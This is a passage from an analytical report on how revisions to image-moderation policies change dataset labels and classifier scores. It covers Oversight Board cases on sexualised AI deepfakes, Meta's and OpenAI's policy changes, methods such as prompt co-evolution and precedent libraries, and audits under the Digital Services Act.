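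The first draft changes six labels, all from "block" to "allow". One of these changes is a mistake, because picture 7 is propaganda and the draft allows it on the basis of its heading. The trial also shows that the old rule never covered picture 10.

The final rule also differs from the old one on six pictures, but not the same six. Five go from "block" to "allow", and picture 10 goes from "allow" to "block". A team that only counted changed labels would see no difference between the two revisions.

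Some reviewers may still want to block picture 4 because the crowd in it is celebrating. The enforcement guideline should explain that the rule concerns the attitude the picture conveys, not the attitude of the people in it, and include picture 4 as an example. Pictures 3 and 8 remain blocked, even though a teacher or a model maker could have a good reason to want them. The team can accept these blocks for now and record both pictures as the starting point for the next revision.

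### Old labels under a new rule

A classifier that applied the old rule perfectly would get all ten pictures right under the old labels but only four (pictures 2, 3, 7 and 8) under the final ones, without any change to the classifier. A classifier that applied the final rule perfectly would get only four right under the old labels.

Boundary cases exaggerate this effect because the team picks them for their sensitivity to the rule. But a revision can also change many labels in a large dataset. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had moderators label 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu for hostility between men and women. They then added four exceptions, including ones for legal advice and for factual discussion of one individual. The exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A classifier that applied the new policy perfectly would therefore score only 80% on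 the old labels, and a mediocre one that followed the old policy could score higher.

UnsafeBench's labels follow OpenAI's 2022 policy for DALL·E, so a filter that correctly follows the company's current, looser rules on public figures would lose points on the benchmark's political images.

A benchmark should therefore include the full text and date of the policy behind its labels. Its builders can also record facts about each image, as Song and colleagues did, so that a program can compute most of the new labels when the policy changes. People then need to review only the images for which the new rule depends on a fact nobody recorded.

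To compare its classifier before and after a category is revised, a service should test both versions on the new labels. If it scores the old version on the old labels instead, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the classifier and how much from the change in the category's definition.

### The 2024 cases on sexualised AI images

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerned two AI-generated pictures of nude women who resembled public figures, one Indian and one American. A user reported the picture resembling the Indian figure on Instagram, but Meta closed the report automatically when nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. It had already stored a digital fingerprint of the picture resembling the American figure, so it automatically removed a new copy from Facebook.

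Both pictures broke a rule in Meta's bullying and harassment policy against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". The Board agreed that Meta should remove them but thought most users would not understand the rule. "Photoshop" is too narrow a term to cover images made with generative AI. The word "derogatory" and the rule's place in the bullying policy suggest a personal attack, but people also post such pictures to attract an audience or make money. The user who posted the second picture said it was meant to entertain.

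The Board therefore recommended that Meta replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", replace "photoshop" with a broader term, and move the rule to its policy on adult sexual exploitation. That policy already covered intimate images shared without consent, but it required some sign that the person had not consented. The Board also recommended that Meta count evidence that a picture is AI-generated or manipulated as a sign that the person did not consent.

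Meta agreed only to replace the word "photoshop". Meta's *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024) explains that the existing rule requires no evidence about consent, so changing "derogatory" to "non-consensual" could narrow it. This is a good objection to changing the word alone. "Non-consensual" is clearer to users, but reviewers might have to leave up a degrading picture because they had no evidence that the woman objected. The Board's fourth recommendation would have largely solved this problem, but Meta promised only to assess it. The company wanted people to be able to share AI-edited images as art, entertainment or empowerment. It also argued that some sexualised political satire is degrading but not exploitative, and that the harsher penalties for sexual exploitation would be too severe for it.

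### The 2026 case on a private person

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, decided in June 2026, concerned an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it for pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports. One of the users then told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta's specialists decided to leave the video up but show it only to adults.

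Under Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate images, a picture or video must meet three conditions:

- It is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
- The person is nude or "near nude", engages in sexual activity or takes a sexually suggestive pose.
- There is a sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a report from the person shown, or confirmation from the police or the media.

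Meta agreed that the woman was "near nude" under this rule, because the rule counts lingerie. It did not consider her "near nude" under its nudity or harassment rules, which use a narrower definition. The company said the broader definition catches the kind of private picture that abusers share, but would remove too many harmless posts if it applied everywhere. The distinction is reasonable, but a classifier trained on a single "near nude" label could not apply all three rules correctly.

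Meta and the Board disagreed mainly about consent. Meta said it had no indication that the video showed a real person, and that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it. The same eight-second video could therefore get a different label depending on who reported it. The Board overturned Meta's decision and argued that AI-generated sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default.

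It asked Meta to add such impersonation of real people to the signs of missing consent. This request is narrower than its 2024 proposal, which covered all AI-generated or manipulated sexual images. It also recommended a separate reporting category for such impersonation and a way for users to choose friends or relatives who could report for them.

The new sign of missing consent would not have settled this case by itself, because a reviewer would still have needed to know that the woman was real. That evidence came from her friend, and Meta does not accept a friend's report as proof of missing consent. Designated reporters would help, but a woman who has closed her account may have no way to designate anyone. Some Board members also wanted Meta to consider reports from people who recognise someone who has no account.

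The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta assessed the video under the wrong policy. It treats sharing an intimate image and fabricating someone's likeness as different harms that need separate rules. Under a rule on impersonation, reviewers would not have to decide whether a tight dress and a glimpse of underwear amount to near nudity.

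An image service could adopt the Board's presumption more easily than a platform could, because it knows the picture is AI-generated and may have the photograph the user uploaded. But it could not use Meta's main test of consent, a report from the woman, before showing the picture.

### What Meta adopted

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules are not binding, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. If the Board overturns a decision to leave a video up, Meta has to remove the video but can keep the definition it used to allow it. Meta replies to each recommendation within 60 days.

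| Recommendation | Meta's response | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: Move the rule to adult sexual exploitation | Did not expect to move it | The rule remains under bullying and harassment |
| 2024: Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Did not expect to replace it | "Derogatory" remains |
| 2024: Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Agreed | Apparently dropped from the US English text, but still in the UK one |
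| 2024: Treat AI generation or manipulation as a sign of missing consent | Agreed to assess it | Not adopted |
| 2026: Treat sexualised AI impersonation of real people as such a sign | Called it not "operationally feasible" | Not adopted |
| 2026: Let designated friends and relatives report | Assessing it | Undecided |
| 2026: Add a reporting category for sexualised AI impersonation | Assessing it | Undecided |

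In October 2025, Meta added AI-generated pictures to the second condition of its rule on intimate images. The Oversight Board welcomed the change but regarded it as a reframing of its 2024 advice, because reviewers still need separate evidence that the person did not consent. Meta has also extended its ban on promoting "nudify" apps beyond nudity to cover "AI kissing" apps, which make fake pictures of people kissing.

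Meta agreed to the small change to "photoshop" in September 2024, but the Board found in June 2026 that the word was still there. The US English version of Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy now refers to "Derogatory sexualized drawings", while the UK version, *Bullying and harassment*, still has "photoshop or drawings". According to Meta's *Community Standards*, the US English text is the most up to date, so a reviewer or researcher who relied on the UK version could use an outdated rule without knowing it.

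In its September 2026 reply, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta argues that the new sign of missing consent would lead it to remove AI images that people willingly share of themselves, and it prefers an age limit for those images. The Board had accepted that a presumption would sometimes remove consensual images, but it considered the harm to victims more serious. The Board also pointed out that an age limit does nothing for the woman, since adults can still share the video. Meta and the Board therefore disagree about which error matters more, and a more accurate classifier would not settle that.

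That same month, Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board was also asking Meta to prioritise AI content that users report.

### Meta's 2025 rewrite of its hate speech rule

Meta loosened its hate speech rule in January 2025 and renamed it "Hateful conduct". The company wanted to allow more political debate about immigration and gender. It argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

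Some revisions move an insult from one list to another. The Intercept (2025) obtained examples that Meta gave its reviewers. Meta still prohibited comparing refugees to rodents, but it reclassified comparisons to filth or faeces as a less serious form of insult. Because Meta protects migrants only from the most serious attacks, the examples now listed calling immigrants filthy or comparing them to vomit as allowed. The Intercept found some of these examples convoluted or contradictory, because the guidelines still banned comparisons to "subhumanity".

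The advocacy organisation GLAAD criticised Meta for allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It also objected to the removal of clauses against slurs that attack people for a protected characteristic and against users declaring themselves homophobic, Islamophobic or racist. The first criticism is hard to answer because, if the aim is to allow political and religious debate, it is not obvious why the rule should permit this insult against gay people but not against Catholics, whose beliefs are also debated.

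Old labels can become outdated when a rule changes. For example, an annotator could have labelled the cartoon of two men in straitjackets hateful under Meta's 2024 rule and acceptable a year later.

Most of this wording has survived. Meta still lists the exception for allegations of mental illness. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* (2026) reported in March that the policy still contained an anti-trans term that the Oversight Board had recommended removing. The rule still protects refugees from some attacks. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* found that Meta should remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees.

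### OpenAI's 2025 change for generated images

OpenAI loosened two restrictions when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It replaced its block on images of celebrities and prominent politicians with an opt-out, and it allowed hateful symbols in educational or cultural contexts, because a complete ban would also have blocked legitimate uses.

Joanne Jang also wrote in her essay on the launch that OpenAI let people opt out of being depicted by the model because it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection.

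The opt-out has the same weakness as Meta's reliance on victims' reports, since it protects only people who know about the system and act. It also applies to every picture of the person who opts out, so a politician could use it to prevent satire as well as abuse. The exception for symbols depends on context, which a classifier can easily misjudge.

OpenAI's usage policies have since moved further towards restricting harmful uses instead of particular subjects. But the company's 2026 system cards give no figures for wrongful refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the service now makes the kind of history poster that the 2025 change was supposed to allow.

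### Editing a prompt while growing a test set

The traditional way to make a classifier follow a new rule is to retrain it, but this requires newly labelled images, and the old classifier keeps applying the old rule until retraining is finished. If the classifier instead reads the policy as part of its input, the team can edit the policy text in minutes. But someone may edit the text to fix one complaint, test a few examples and not notice that the change caused errors elsewhere.

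Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool to prevent this. It works in five steps:

1. A language model invents cases that the current policy might handle badly.
2. The user marks the wrong decisions and explains what is wrong with them.
3. The tool generates three similar cases, to check whether the explanation holds beyond the original one.
4. It suggests new wording for the policy, which the user can edit or reject.
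5. It runs the old and new versions on every case saved so far, so the user can see which decisions changed.

Sixteen university students each wrote two moderation policies for text comments, one with the tool and one with a simpler editor that offered no AI help, spending up to ten minutes on each. They then labelled 20 new comments according to their own intentions. The classifier's decisions had an average F1 of 0.69 against those labels when students used the tool and 0.56 when they didn't. With the tool, students also built larger test sets (14.2 cases on average, compared with 7.9), and a larger share of the cases exposed a mistake (52%, compared with 27%). Nine students included concrete examples in their policies when they used the tool, compared with two when they didn't.

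The tool combined several kinds of help, so the study with students cannot show which one mattered most. In a separate simulation, a version without the explanations and similar cases raised accuracy only from 40.3% to 42.8% in one round, while the full process raised it to 50.2%. Over eight rounds, most of the improvement came in the first, and accuracy levelled off at about 59%.

For an image service, the tool would have to generate or edit images instead of writing comments. The team should also keep some images out of the growing test set. If the team rewrites the policy until every saved case is classified correctly, the score on those cases will overstate how well the policy handles new ones.

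### Relabelling a library of precedents

Lu and colleagues' system, called CaseLaw, changes neither the model nor the prompt. It keeps a library of earlier posts with their labels and judges a new post by the most similar ones. A model first converts each post, including any pictures or video, into a structured summary that preserves suspicious passages word for word. The system then turns the summary into an embedding and finds the 16 closest precedents. Each precedent has its own threshold and can vote only if

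similarity(new post, precedent) ≥ the precedent's threshold

The label with the most votes wins. If no precedent is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Suppose five precedents are similar enough to count in the vote on the nursing student's anatomical drawing. Three are labeled "block" and two are labeled "allow", so the system blocks it. The service then adds a medical exception, and moderators change two of the "block" labels to "allow" because those precedents are medical drawings too. The vote is now four to one for "allow", so the system allows the drawing without any retraining.

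The table shows average precision and recall over four levels of risk, before and after the exceptions that changed a fifth of the labels.

| Method | Precision and recall before | Precision and recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% and 49.8% | 45.9% and 46.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |
| CaseLaw, with relabelled precedents | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |

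The trained model probably did so much worse because it had learned the old labels. Retraining on the new ones might have recovered much of the loss, so the result is better evidence against keeping an old model than against retraining. The prompted model lost less but was inaccurate from the start. CaseLaw barely declined, but the researchers simulated the policy change by adding exceptions to a dataset they had built, and a real revision could be messier.

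Relabelling also takes work. The library contained 40,000 posts, so if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 precedents needed new labels. Moderators can find likely candidates by searching for keywords or for posts similar to a few examples, but they may miss some. The library's size and balance also affect performance. The system's average F1 was 83.8% with the full library but 64.0% with only 1,000 precedents. Average F1 also fell, to 69.3%, when the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, because common labels then tended to win the vote.

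The method depends on the summary including the details that determine whether the rule applies. If the summary of an anatomical drawing mentions a nude figure but leaves out the medical labels, its nearest precedents may be pornography, and relabelling medical drawings will not help. Lu and colleagues tested posts in which words conveyed much of the meaning, so an image service would have to check whether summaries of pictures without text include the necessary details.

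A small service with few labelled images can start by editing a prompt and saving every mistake as a test case. A library of precedents makes more sense for a service with many moderators and thousands of past decisions. Retraining is still worthwhile for a stable rule that the classifier has to apply cheaply to billions of images.

### What audits under the Digital Services Act examine

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. An image generator needs the audit only if it is part of one of these services.

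Under Article 37, the auditor checks whether the company meets the act's obligations and any voluntary codes it has joined. On moderation, the company must explain its rules in clear language and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. It must also handle complaints, publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is, and assess the risks its systems pose to society. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.

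These audits mainly test procedures. The act relies on other laws to define illegal content and leaves companies to define most of the legal content they prohibit. It contains no standard definition of nudity or hate speech that an auditor could compare with Meta's. The accuracy indicators have the same limitation, because a company measures its errors against its own rules.

An auditor can still challenge a definition indirectly, by finding that a rule is too vague for users to understand or that a risk assessment misses harm to women that the rule permits. In the 2026 video case, an auditor could object that nobody reviewed the users' reports, and perhaps that Meta had underestimated the risk of sexualised impersonation. The auditor would have much less basis for telling Meta to count a friend's report as evidence of missing consent. The Oversight Board can recommend that change, but Meta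 is free to decline.
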